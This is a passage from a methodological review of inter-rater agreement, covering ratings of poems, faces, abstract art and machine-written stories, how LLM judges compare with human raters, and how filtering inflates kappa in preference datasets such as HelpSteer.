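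The common belief about feeling and meaning rests on comparing the top left cell with the bottom right. In the bottom row, where both questions are fine-grained, agreement is higher for meaning. But the cells differ in texts, raters and coefficients, and a word's dictionary sense is much narrower than a poem's theme. Martindale and Dailey asked about the same poems with both rating scales and essays, which would have been ideal, but their study can't fill a cell without figures for either format. Comparisons within one study are more informative.

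### Changing the format

In *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of news headlines, Fleiss' kappa was 0.34 for whether a headline was emotional at all, 0.22 for how intense the emotion was, and 0.09 for which emotion was dominant. The student linguists studied by Imamovic and colleagues generally agreed more on whether a sentence was evaluative than on the kind of evaluation. Agreement on both tone and evaluative language therefore fell as the questions got finer, although the finer questions were also about something slightly different.

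A finer format can raise or lower agreement, depending on the question. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), raters judged long answers to clinical questions either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Judging each sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. This is probably because raters can check a medical claim on its own, but need the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. If so, researchers can't apply the same correction for format to every question.

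### Merging labels after the fact

An apparently easy way to match formats is to merge the fine labels into coarse ones after rating. Suppose two raters each read 80 passages and label each passage with one of eight emotions, four positive (joy, love, hope and relief) and four negative (anger, fear, sadness and disgust). They agree on 48 passages, a raw agreement of 0.60. If each rater uses every emotion ten times, the expected chance agreement is 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.54.

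If we replace each emotion with "positive" or "negative", the 48 matches remain matches. If 24 of the 32 disagreements were between two positive or two negative emotions, such as anger and disgust, these become matches too, and raw agreement rises to 72 out of 80, or 0.90. Chance agreement rises to 0.50, and kappa rises to (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

The first row below shows this result. In the second row, only 8 of the disagreements are between two positive or two negative emotions. In the third, the passages come from a gloomy novel, and each rater uses each negative emotion 18 times and each positive emotion twice.

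| Passages | Disagreements on the same side | Raw agreement, before and after merging | Kappa, before and after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24 of 32 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.54, 0.80 |
| Balanced | 8 of 32 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Mostly negative | 24 of 32 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.44 |

Raw agreement rises in every row, but kappa falls in two of them. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so it rises only if merging removes a larger share of the observed disagreements than of those expected by chance. In the gloomy novel, merging removes 75% of the observed disagreements but 77% of the expected ones, because nearly all the labels were negative before merging. In the balanced passages, it also removes 75% of the observed disagreements, but only 43% of the expected ones. If the raters' disagreements in the balanced passages were spread evenly over all pairs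 of emotions, merging would leave kappa unchanged.

Merging labels can't lower raw agreement, because it can't turn a match into a mismatch. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a paper on labels for the steps that AI agents take, proves this for a measure of overlap and warns against treating the rise in agreement as evidence for the merger. In its data, agreement was 0.982 with 24 labels, 0.986 with eight, and also 0.986 when every step had the same label.

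Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that almost any table with three or more categories contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. In his example, the parents in 200 couples each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Raw agreement was 0.70 and kappa was 0.49. Merging the first two descriptions raises raw agreement to 0.82 but lowers kappa to 0.31, while merging the last two raises them to 0.78 and 0.56. In a larger table of fathers' and sons' occupations, where kappa starts at 0.18, successive mergers can raise it to 0.41 or lower it to −0.28. An analyst who chooses which categories to merge after seeing the ratings therefore has considerable control over kappa.

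Merging categories that raters often confuse may raise agreement only slightly. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two native speakers sorted 1,000 Arabic posts by the kind of anxiety they expressed. One of the pairs they confused most often was sociopolitical anxiety and a leftover category. Merging these two categories raised kappa only from 0.378 to 0.403.

Results that aren't corrected for chance need particular care. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five readers labelled the emotion in each short text, and on average 1.81 of them chose the most popular emotion. After the researchers grouped the emotions into broader categories, the average rose to 2.95, a majority. Chance could explain a large part of a rise like this, because random labels match more often when there are fewer categories. If ninety equally common emotions were combined into nine groups,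 the average for five people labelling at random would rise from about 1.1 to 1.9.

Philippov and colleagues took the lexicographers' original choices and merged the senses that a learners' dictionary treats as one concept. All three lexicographers had chosen the same fine sense for 35.5% of the words. With the coarse senses, this rose to 63.1%, and kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.74. To check whether any merger would have raised agreement as much, the researchers made 1,000 random mergers with the same number and sizes of groups. These raised kappa by 0.09 on average, and none raised it by as much as the real merger's 0.20.

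Any merger of that size would produce a little under half of the rise, and the rest comes from joining senses that the experts confused. One passage mentioned "fundamental insights" into how cancer works. One lexicographer chose the sense "involving basic facts or principles", another chose "far-reaching", and the third thought both fitted perfectly. Any difference in how they understood the sentence probably wouldn't matter to a reader.

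The size of the effect is less certain. The dictionary's groups came from the researchers' own company, and three public ways of grouping senses gave kappas between 0.58 and 0.68. If the chance correction allowed for the number of senses each word has, kappa would rise from 0.43 to 0.60. The passages were also unusually hard, because the researchers had picked those where language models disagreed with the existing label. Still, the raters, texts and answers stayed the same, so some of the disagreement about meaning clearly came from how finely the list divided the senses.

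### Changing the subject

Kramer and colleagues used the opposite design with faces, keeping the format fixed and varying the trait that raters judged. Students rated 200 photographs from 1 to 7, then rated them all again in the same sitting without advance notice. Ten students rated each trait, and each student rated only one, so that finding a face attractive couldn't influence how trustworthy it seemed. The figures here are for the 100 faces that the students didn't recognise.

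When students rated photographs, the average correlation between two students was 0.79 for gender (from very feminine to very masculine) but only 0.37 for dominance. The format can't explain this difference, since the photographs, scale and procedure were the same for both. But students were also less consistent with themselves about dominance, with a correlation between a student's first and second ratings of 0.62, compared with 0.87 for gender.

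Self-consistency sets a ceiling on agreement. Leaving aside differences in severity, all the variance in ratings is shared, private or error, so

agreement between raters = shared variance / total variance

self-consistency = (shared variance + private variance) / total variance

Private variance can't be negative, so raters who are equally consistent can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. If their consistency differs, the highest possible correlation between them is the square root of the product of their self-consistencies. A rater with a self-consistency of 0.9 and another with 0.4 could correlate at no more than 0.6, even if they had the same view of every face.

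Dividing agreement by self-consistency gives the shared part of stable judgement. This is 0.79 / 0.87, or 91%, for gender, and 0.37 / 0.62, or 60%, for dominance. Had the students rated dominance as consistently as gender, with the same mix of shared and private judgement, they would have agreed at about 0.52. Inconsistency therefore explains some of the difference between the traits, but much of it comes from students having different and stable ideas of who looks dominant. (Kramer and colleagues' beholder index puts the shared part lower, at 79% and 45%, perhaps because it counts it as private taste when one rater spreads scores more widely than another.)

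The abstract paintings in Leder and colleagues' study are an even clearer case. A woman's two sets of ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.71, nearly as high as the 0.80 for faces. But agreement between different women was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for faces.

Even when two traits are rated on the same scale, the faces may vary more on one trait than on the other. Half of the photographs were of men and half of women, which guaranteed a wide spread on the gender scale. Nothing similar guaranteed a wide spread in dominance, and a narrower range lowers agreement.

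### Fourteen questions about three artworks

Specker and colleagues came closer to a fully matched comparison by having the same hundred students rate abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on all fourteen scales. Half of the students studied art history and half psychology. A later replication used another 50 people. The figures below are the beholder index, the private share of stable judgement, for some of the scales.

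| Scale | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Warm–cold | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Happy–sad | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Heavy–light | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Smooth–rough | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Lively–still | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Negative–positive | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Dislike–like | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Bodily–spiritual | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Uninteresting–interesting | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With the format fixed, the private share still ranges from about a third to nearly all, and the order of the scales is similar in the replication. So the subject of the question matters, at least for abstract art. The result also fits the idea that people agree more about tone than about what they like. Judgements on the bodily–spiritual scale, the closest to an interpretive judgement, were almost entirely private.

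This result calls for caution. Agreement on the two scales closest to valence, happy–sad and negative–positive, differs by 0.23 in the original study and 0.33 in the replication, so it varies even among questions about tone. The word "negative" may also have led some students to give their opinion of the picture.

Agreement also depended on whether a scale suited the image. For happy–sad, the private share was 0.20 when the original students saw only the colours from an artwork and 0.88 when they saw only the lines. Perhaps "spiritual" was just an odd word for these pictures. Specker and colleagues expect people would agree more if researchers used only terms that suited the work, as critics do.

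The biggest problem is that the researchers chose three fairly similar artworks. If all three were about equally interesting on average, there would be almost no shared variance, and the private share would be close to 1 even if people's tastes were much alike in general. Raters may have agreed more on warm–cold simply because the three works differed in colour.

### A separate coefficient for interpretation

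Some researchers would object to using the same statistic for every question. *On the choice of measures of reliability and validity in the content-analysis* (Oleinik, Popova and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes comprehension, where a reader tries to recover the author's message, from interpretation, where the reader brings a new perspective to the text. It associates comprehension with scholarly articles and interpretation with novels and poems.

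For comprehension, they recommend Krippendorff's alpha or the similar Scott's pi, which in their view assume that raters are interchangeable and that the text has a true distribution of categories. For interpretation, they recommend Cohen's kappa or Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, which assume no such distribution.

Their evidence is limited. Four of the researchers coded 57 scholarly texts that three of them had written. They coded no literary texts, and their software couldn't calculate kappa. S followed another measure of similarity between raters more closely than alpha did, but across only six pairs of raters.

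The distinction between comprehension and interpretation is useful, but following the recommendation would make agreement on tone and meaning harder to compare. When the four researchers applied a common set of codes to all the texts, average agreement between pairs of raters was 0.42 measured by alpha and 0.67 measured by S, for the same answers. A study that reported alpha for tone and S for theme could therefore find more agreement on theme only because it used a different statistic.

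S also depends directly on the format. A raw agreement of 0.60 gives an S of 0.20 with two categories and 0.54 with eight, even if nobody uses six of the eight. S has the same problem with merging. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) includes a proof that there are always categories whose merger raises S. A researcher would also have to decide in advance whether a poem has a correct reading, even though agreement among readers is part of the evidence on that question.

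### What a decisive study would look like

To tell whether the gap comes from a question's subject or its format, a study would need to have the same raters answer matched questions about the same texts, then answer them again later. The questions could be:

| Format | Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 7 | How negative or positive is the feeling the poem expresses? | Does the poem reject or endorse its speaker's attitude? |
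| One of eight labels | Which emotion is strongest? | Which theme is most important? |
| One sentence | What feeling does the poem express? | What does the poem suggest about people or the world? |

Comparing the columns within a row would show the effect of the subject, and comparing the rows within a column would show the effect of the format. The same coders would have to sort the one-sentence answers in both columns under the same rules, because grouping feelings more broadly than themes would itself create a difference in agreement.

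Raters should answer the tone and meaning questions on different days, with half answering the tone questions first, so that deciding a poem is bleak doesn't shape their answer about its theme. They should answer both sets again at least a week later, when they are less likely to remember their first answers. Forty poems would be a reasonable start. The researchers would also need a pilot study to find poems that differ about as much in their attitude to the speaker as in their tone. Otherwise, raters could agree more about tone merely because the poems varied more in tone, as a mix of elegies and nursery rhymes would.

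If raters still agreed more about tone in every row, even after dividing agreement by self-consistency, the common belief would have good support. If that difference disappeared in the rows where both questions had the same format, earlier studies had mostly been measuring the effect of format. The result could also vary from row to row, as it did for the clinical answers.

No published study seems to have done all this. Belfi and colleagues used matched scales for the valence and appeal of poems, but did not ask what the poems meant. In *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems*, 128 readers read each poem twice before rating it from 1 to 7 for how joyful or sad it was, how beautifully written it was, and how much they liked it. These ratings also covered tone and quality but not meaning.

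Perhaps the closest study is *Predicting subjective ratings of affect and comprehensibility with text features* (Tilmatine, Lüdtke and Jacobs, 2024). The researchers divided two excerpts from Goethe's *Faust* into 141 short pages and had 31 students each read one excerpt. The students rated every page on seven-point scales for valence, arousal, liking and comprehensibility. The comprehensibility scale measured how clear a page seemed, so two readers could both give a page a seven and still understand it differently. The researchers wanted to predict average ratings from features of the text, and they collected only one set of ratings.

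Their data also show why matched scales are not enough. The pages' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.83 for valence and 0.48 for arousal, so the variance between pages was about three times as large for valence. Readers would probably have agreed more on valence for that reason alone. But the students needed only about 45 minutes for an excerpt, so adding a question about meaning and a second session would not be a large burden.

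## Rating machine-written stories trait by trait

Researchers who evaluate machine-written stories often ask the same raters about several traits in a single format, which few studies of poems do. These ratings should show whether people agree more about feeling than about other qualities. However, the traits correspond only roughly to tone and interpretation. The studies below asked how much emotion a story arouses or conveys and how complex or layered it is, but not whether its tone was positive or negative, or what it meant.

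### Fourteen tests of creativity

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), an early example, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues turned 126 suggestions from eight writers and writing teachers into fourteen yes-or-no tests of a story's creativity. Following the Consensual Assessment Technique, they recruited ten other experts to apply the tests, including professors of creative writing, literary agents and trained fiction writers. The 48 stories came in groups of four, each with one story from *The New Yorker* and three of similar length that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had written from a one-sentence summary of the magazine story's plot. Three experts judged each story.

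Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41 across the tests. The table below uses figures from *Art or Artifice?* for the two tests with the most agreement, the two with the least, and two in between. The last column, calculated from the published pass rates, gives the kappa that would result if experts passed each author's stories at that author's usual rate but otherwise answered at random.

| Test | *New Yorker* stories that passed | Machine stories that passed | Kappa | Kappa from differences between authors alone |
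|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the story have both surface and subtext? | 89% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Would an average reader get an original idea from it? | 75% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Does the ending feel natural and earned? | 92% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Does it balance inner life and outward action in an emotionally flexible way? | 92% | 24% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Does it balance scenes and summary? | 92% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
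| Do its elements form a unified, satisfying whole? | 92% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Experts agreed most on subtext, the closest of these questions to an interpretive judgement, and less than average on emotional flexibility. This is close to the reverse of the common belief that people agree more about feeling than about meaning. But the subtext test covers only whether a story has a second level of meaning, so two experts who both answered yes could have had different meanings in mind.

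The last column suggests another reason for caution, since nearly all the agreement on subtext could come from the experts finding it in *New Yorker* stories and not in machine-written ones. Only the test of original ideas has a kappa well above the calculated value, so on that test the experts also seem to have agreed about individual stories.

The experts' total scores, from 0 to 14, correlated at 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all the tests together. Adding up fourteen answers reduces noise, but the totals also reflect the gap between authors. *New Yorker* stories passed 11.9 tests on average, GPT-3.5's about 1.2, and the other two models' about 4. Two experts who could recognise professional fiction would have produced similar totals even if they agreed on little else.

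### Psychological depth in closely matched stories

By 2026, researchers could compare machine-written stories that were much closer in quality. They used a five-trait scale from *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Authenticity is how well a story captures genuine human experience, and narrative complexity is how rich and intricate its plot and characters are. The other three traits concern the rater's response. "Emotion provoked" is how strong an emotion the story makes the rater feel, which is different from the story's tone. The other two are how much the story makes the rater empathise with the characters and how well it holds attention.

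*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, write deeper fiction than other models. The researchers generated 60 pairs of about 500-word stories from 20 prompts. In one prompt, a front-yard tree knocks at the door during a storm and asks to come in. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and the other twenty compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training.

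Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose one story on each of the five traits and then one overall, and they could not call a tie.

| Question | Raw agreement | Alpha, choices recorded by position | Alpha, choices recorded by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.186 | 0.12 |
| Emotion provoked | 54.1% | 0.082 | −0.01 |
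| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 | 0.06 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 | 0.05 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 | 0.03 |

The third column gives the study's main results, for which the researchers recorded each choice as the first or second story on the screen. Empathy and emotion provoked have the highest values and narrative complexity has the lowest, which gives some support to the idea that people agree more about feeling. But all the values are low. Seven people answering 60 such questions at random would usually produce an alpha within about 0.06 of zero, so only empathy is clearly above chance.

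The result for emotion is especially fragile. The students chose the reasoning model's story as the more emotional one 65% of the time. Two raters who each chose it at random at that rate would agree on about 54.5% of pairs, slightly more than these students did. Alpha for emotion therefore fell to −0.006 when the researchers recorded choices by model instead of by position. The students tended to find the reasoning models' stories more emotional, but they did not agree on which pairs were exceptions.

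The other figures in the last column come from the same calculation, using the published raw agreement and preference rates for the other questions. Empathy still ranks first, but emotion falls below narrative complexity. Recording choices by position better measures whether two people pick the same story, because a shared preference for one model's stories is real agreement. But the ranking of traits depends on how choices are recorded, so it is weak evidence about feeling in general.

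The higher agreement on empathy also came from the GPT stories. In the DeepSeek pairs, empathy's alpha was 0.050, almost the same as for narrative complexity (0.049) and lower than for engagement (0.101). More pairs would give a more precise estimate of how much these seven students agree, but testing whether other readers also agree more about empathy would require more raters, from more than one university.

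### Why the 2024 ratings were more reliable

Harel-Canada and colleagues had five students rate 97 stories on five-point scales and reported an alpha of 0.72. The September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compares this directly with the new ratings' average alpha of 0.070 and calls the difference a dramatic drop. The November version, the source of the other figures here, calculates reliability the same way for both sets of ratings. It gives a single-rater reliability of 0.24 for the 2024 data, which is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.72 because both figures should describe agreement between individual raters. The recalculated figures are therefore the safer comparison. The ones below give the reliability of the average of five raters, estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula for the 2026 pairs.

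| Trait | 2024 stories | 2026 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Emotion provoked | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Engagement | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Authenticity | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Empathy comes first in both columns. Agreement on narrative complexity was low enough in 2026 to suggest that people can't agree on it, but the 2024 raters agreed on it about as well as on most of the other traits. Its reliability that year was only slightly lower than that of emotion provoked.

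The most likely reason for the overall drop is that the 2024 stories differed more in quality. They included popular and unpopular stories from Reddit as well as the output of five language models, some of them small and weak. If nothing else changed, halving the spread of quality would lower a single rater's reliability from 0.24 to about 0.07, close to the new study's 0.08. But the format also changed to a forced choice, which makes ratings less reliable because it records slight and strong preferences in the same way. The two studies don't show how much of the drop comes from each change.

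### Different priorities or careless answers

Low agreement could mean that the students had different but settled tastes, or that they often guessed. In the November version, the researchers argue that the students had different tastes. They estimated how well each trait predicted each student's overall choice. Engagement and authenticity mattered most for two of the students, while two others seemed to give weight to nearly every trait. For six of the seven, the kappa between the overall choice and the trait that best matched it was between 0.47 and 0.83, whereas random clicking would have produced values near zero.

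The students' comments fit this account. The class split four to three over two versions of a story in which a forgotten god rewards a girl who visits his shrine all her life. One student preferred the first version because it showed the stages of life in a straightforward way, while another preferred the second because it went deeper into the god's character.

This is good evidence that the students were not answering at random, but it doesn't show that they weighed the traits differently. With only 60 choices per student and five overlapping traits, the estimated weights are imprecise. A student who liked one story overall might also have credited it with most of the traits, which would make the traits look like reasons for the choice.

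The students' agreement on complexity and authenticity was about as low as their agreement on the overall choice. Weighing the traits differently could lead students to different overall choices, but it can't explain why they disagreed about the traits themselves.

The students' overall preferences are stronger evidence of stable tastes. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, and another in only 36.7%. Guessing would give a figure near 50%, and so would a habit of choosing the first story, because the researchers randomised the order. At least the student with the 80% figure must have responded to something that the reasoning models' stories had in common.

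The researchers also note that all seven students chose the same story in three pairs, and take this as a sign that the scale still works when the difference is clear. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Seven people flipping coins would all agree on one pair in 64 on average, so chance alone would produce about one unanimous pair in 60, and three would not be very surprising.

The checks on attention are not decisive either. The fastest student spent a median of 108 seconds on a pair, very little time to read about 1,000 words and answer six questions. The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was a professional reader with a steady pace and removing the answers barely changed the averages. But removing the answers of someone who guessed would barely change the averages either. The September version more cautiously says that noise, personal taste and a scale too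 coarse to separate close pairs may all have contributed. That reading seems better, since nobody judged the same pair twice.

### A Persian study in which emotion had no lead

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found no sign that raters agree more about emotion. Five graduate students, all native speakers of Persian, rated 200 very short literary texts from 1 to 3 on six traits. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. A typical text compares the memory of an absent person to a flag of peace amid a riot of thoughts.

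| Trait | Reliability of the five-rater average |
|---|---|
| Elaboration (specific, sensory detail) | 0.557 |
| Fluency (number of distinct ideas) | 0.491 |
| Overall creativity | 0.489 |
| Emotion (strength and vividness) | 0.415 |
| Attractiveness | 0.399 |
| Originality | 0.395 |

The instructions help to explain this order. For fluency, a text with one simple idea scored 1 and a text with three or more scored 3, so raters could score it almost by counting ideas. For emotion, they had to judge whether a feeling was "recognizable but mild" or "highly emotional and impactful". They were not asked whether the emotion was positive or negative. The texts were also all about hope, despair, longing, love or friendship, so few can have been emotionally neutral, which would lower reliability.

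The differences between traits are too small to support a firm ranking. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single rater was about 0.12 for emotion, 0.16 for fluency and 0.20 for elaboration, and Modarres and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The results show that asking about emotion doesn't always produce more agreement than asking about ideas or detail. Agreement may depend more on how concrete the instructions are.

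Ratings of overall creativity were more reliable than ratings of emotion here, but in the depth study the overall choice was among the least reliable judgements. This may be partly because Modarres and colleagues told raters what each creativity score meant, while the undergraduates chose a favourite story by whatever standard they liked.

### Two kinds of reader

If raters want different things from a story, studies with different raters could reach opposite verdicts on the same writing. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used this idea to explain why some studies find that people prefer machine-written fiction and others find the reverse. They combined five collections, which together had 1,471 stories and 101 raters, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of themes and changes in sentiment. They then trained a statistical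 model for each rater to predict from these features which of two stories that rater had scored higher.

Marco and colleagues sorted the raters into two groups by the features that best predicted their preferences. The first group, mostly lay readers, responded to the surface of the prose, including its vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. The second group, mostly experts, responded more to the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, rhetorical devices and shifts in sentiment. They call the second group holistic readers. Creative-writing students were split between the two. The grouping used no information about the raters' expertise, so its close match with expertise was not built into the method.

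On this account, the first group will like a model's rich but readable sentences, while the second will dislike its predictable themes and steadily cheerful mood. In four of the collections, the share of preferences for machine-written texts varied as expected.

| Raters | Human texts | Machine texts | Preferences for machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | Synopses by a small language model | 57.59% |
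| 10 creative-writing students | Five stories from one comic prompt | Stories by 12 language models | 22.95% |
| 6 literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Synopses by GPT-4 | 13.12% |
| 7 of the experts who applied the fourteen tests | *New Yorker* stories | Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.16% |

The two groups of raters judged different texts, which makes their preferences hard to compare. The business students compared machine output with ordinary film synopses, while the experts compared it with work by professional authors. Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories if they had read them.

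The same problem affects the two profiles, because a feature can predict preferences only if it varies among the stories a rater has read. Sentiment varied much more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's, so anyone who preferred Pron's for any reason would seem to care about sentiment. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish what causes the preferences, and that their division between experts and others is approximate.

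Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas ran a better test in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* by giving experts and non-experts the same stories. The stories were about five sentences long and came from 60 people and 60 language models. Non-experts rated the machine-written stories as more creative than the human ones, but experts did not. The non-experts' ratings tended to follow linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, while the experts' followed the complexity of the content.

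This supports Marco and colleagues' explanation, since the difference can't come from the texts. But there were only two experts, both psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so their shared preferences may not be typical of experts.

### An LLM judge that nearly always chose the same side

The depth study also tested an LLM judge, which scored each story on its own, from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. The researchers had tried several versions of three language models on the 2024 stories and used the best version for each trait. On those stories, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.644 with the average human ratings. On the new pairs, the judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of 60 cases (98.3%), while the students gave reasoning models 55.2% of their overall votes.

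One percentage is a share of the students' votes and the other is a share of the judge's choices, so they can differ widely even if the judge predicts the majority perfectly. If four of the seven students had preferred the reasoning model in every pair, it would have won 57% of the votes, but a judge that always sided with the majority would have chosen it 100% of the time.

This judge matched the students' majority in only 64.9% of cases, averaged over the traits and the overall choice. It failed most clearly on the DeepSeek pairs. Students leaned towards the older V3, giving R1 42.9% of their votes, but the judge chose R1 in 19 of the 20 pairs. In one of those 19, all seven students preferred V3, while the judge scored R1 higher by only 0.12 points on the five-point scale.

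Two stories written for the prompt "Hide something from your reader until the very end" show what the judge's scores leave out. In GPT-4o's story, a girl called Lucy eats breakfast with her grandmother, then sits in the garden with a photograph of her brother, who turns out to be dead. In GPT-5's story, an unnamed narrator watches someone pack up a family home, and the last line reveals that the narrator is the house.

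All seven students found GPT-4o's story better at creating empathy, and six found it more emotional. Five found GPT-5's story more engaging, and five found it more complex. Overall, five preferred GPT-4o's story. The judge scored GPT-5's story higher on every trait, so its scores did not show the trade-off between feeling and complexity in the students' votes.

Checking whether the judges agreed would not have revealed the problem. All five versions of the judge strongly favoured the reasoning models, although three of them used the same underlying model and so were not independent checks. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, reliability was 0.86 to 0.94 for LLM judges' ratings of the stories, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 for non-experts. The LLM judges' consistency showed only that they had similar standards, and they shared the non-experts' preference for machine-written stories.

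One of these standards may be a matter of style. The depth judge tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because it hardly differed between the two DeepSeek models.

In the Persian study, LLM judges' scores matched human ratings especially poorly on emotion and attractiveness. For the human-written texts, seven judges' scores correlated with the human averages at 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness, compared with 0.40 for originality. Unreliable human ratings don't explain the difference, since the students' ratings of originality were slightly less reliable than their ratings of the other two traits.

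Newer models have since replaced the writers and judges tested in these studies, so the percentages may now be different. A better judge might predict the majority's choice more often, but if it gives each story only one score per trait, it still can't tell whether raters all agree on a pair or split four to three.

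## What a preference choice records

The undergraduates in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* answered six questions about each pair of stories, but raters who produce training data for language models usually make one choice per pair. Anyone using the data has to infer from that choice what the raters thought of an answer's tone, accuracy or meaning.

### From two answers to one choice

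MultiPref is a public collection of about 10,000 preference pairs. Four raters judged each pair, and they could prefer either answer, slightly or significantly, or call a tie. One pair answers a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays" from one answer and "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing" from the other.

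A rater choosing between the two recipes has to settle several things the question leaves open, all in a single answer. The request could mean a usable recipe with a few invented words, or a comic poem that happens to mention beans. The rater may also notice whether the nonsense sounds playful or laboured, whether the lines scan, and whether the beans would be edible.

Suppose three raters compare answers 1 and 2 on style and on usefulness as a recipe. In the invented figures below, positive numbers favour answer 1. Each rater multiplies each number by how much they care about that trait, then adds the results.

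| Rater | Style | Usefulness | Weights (style, usefulness) | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 | 3, 1 | +4 | Answer 1 |
| B | +2 | −2 | 1, 3 | −4 | Answer 2 |
| C | −2 | +2 | 1, 3 | +4 | Answer 1 |

Raters A and B agree exactly about both traits but make opposite choices because A cares more about style. Raters A and C make the same choice although they disagree about both traits. In a dataset that records only choices, A and C agree, and B disagrees with both.

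Some collections do ask for reasons. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), raters chose the more helpful of two answers and then picked one reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. "More helpful" only repeats the question, and raters with two reasons could give only one. Raters for HelpSteer3, a collection from the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a sentence or two instead. But the standard way of training a reward model uses only the choice.

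De Langis and colleagues also recorded how people read. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse, with three people reading each pair. In 54% of cases, people reread something, most often the answer they ended up choosing. They skipped more words in the answer they rejected, and mostly towards the end, so a good last paragraph may have little effect on the choice. Skimming doesn't seem to be a major cause of disagreement, because raters who disagreed had read about as much of the text as raters who agreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers.

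### How often raters agree

Agreement on general requests, such as questions and coding problems, should be considered separately from agreement on creative writing, because raters can choose between two explanations by finding a factual mistake in one but can rarely choose between two stories that way.

For general requests, agreement is low to moderate before any filtering. The three raters per pair in de Langis and colleagues' study had an alpha of 0.25, equivalent to about 63% raw agreement if each position won half the time. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another Nvidia collection. Three to five raters scored each HelpSteer2 answer separately, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a weighted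 kappa of 0.489 when raters also compared the answers directly, without the option of a tie.

The same paper gives a final figure of 0.878, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. These much higher figures describe the data after filtering. Raters used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878.

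If four people rate a pair −2, 1, 2 and 2, this procedure deletes the −2 and records the pair as unanimous. Such filtering would make even random answers look reliable. If three people rated every pair at random and we kept only the pairs whose ratings span two points or less, the weighted kappa of those pairs would be about 0.8. The rule would discard 72% of random pairs with three raters but none with five, because at least three of any five ratings are on the same side, and ratings on the same side are never more than two points apart.

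The HelpSteer2 raters agreed moderately before filtering (0.489), so they weren't answering at random. That figure is a much better guide to whether two people would make the same choice than the 0.878 measured after filtering.

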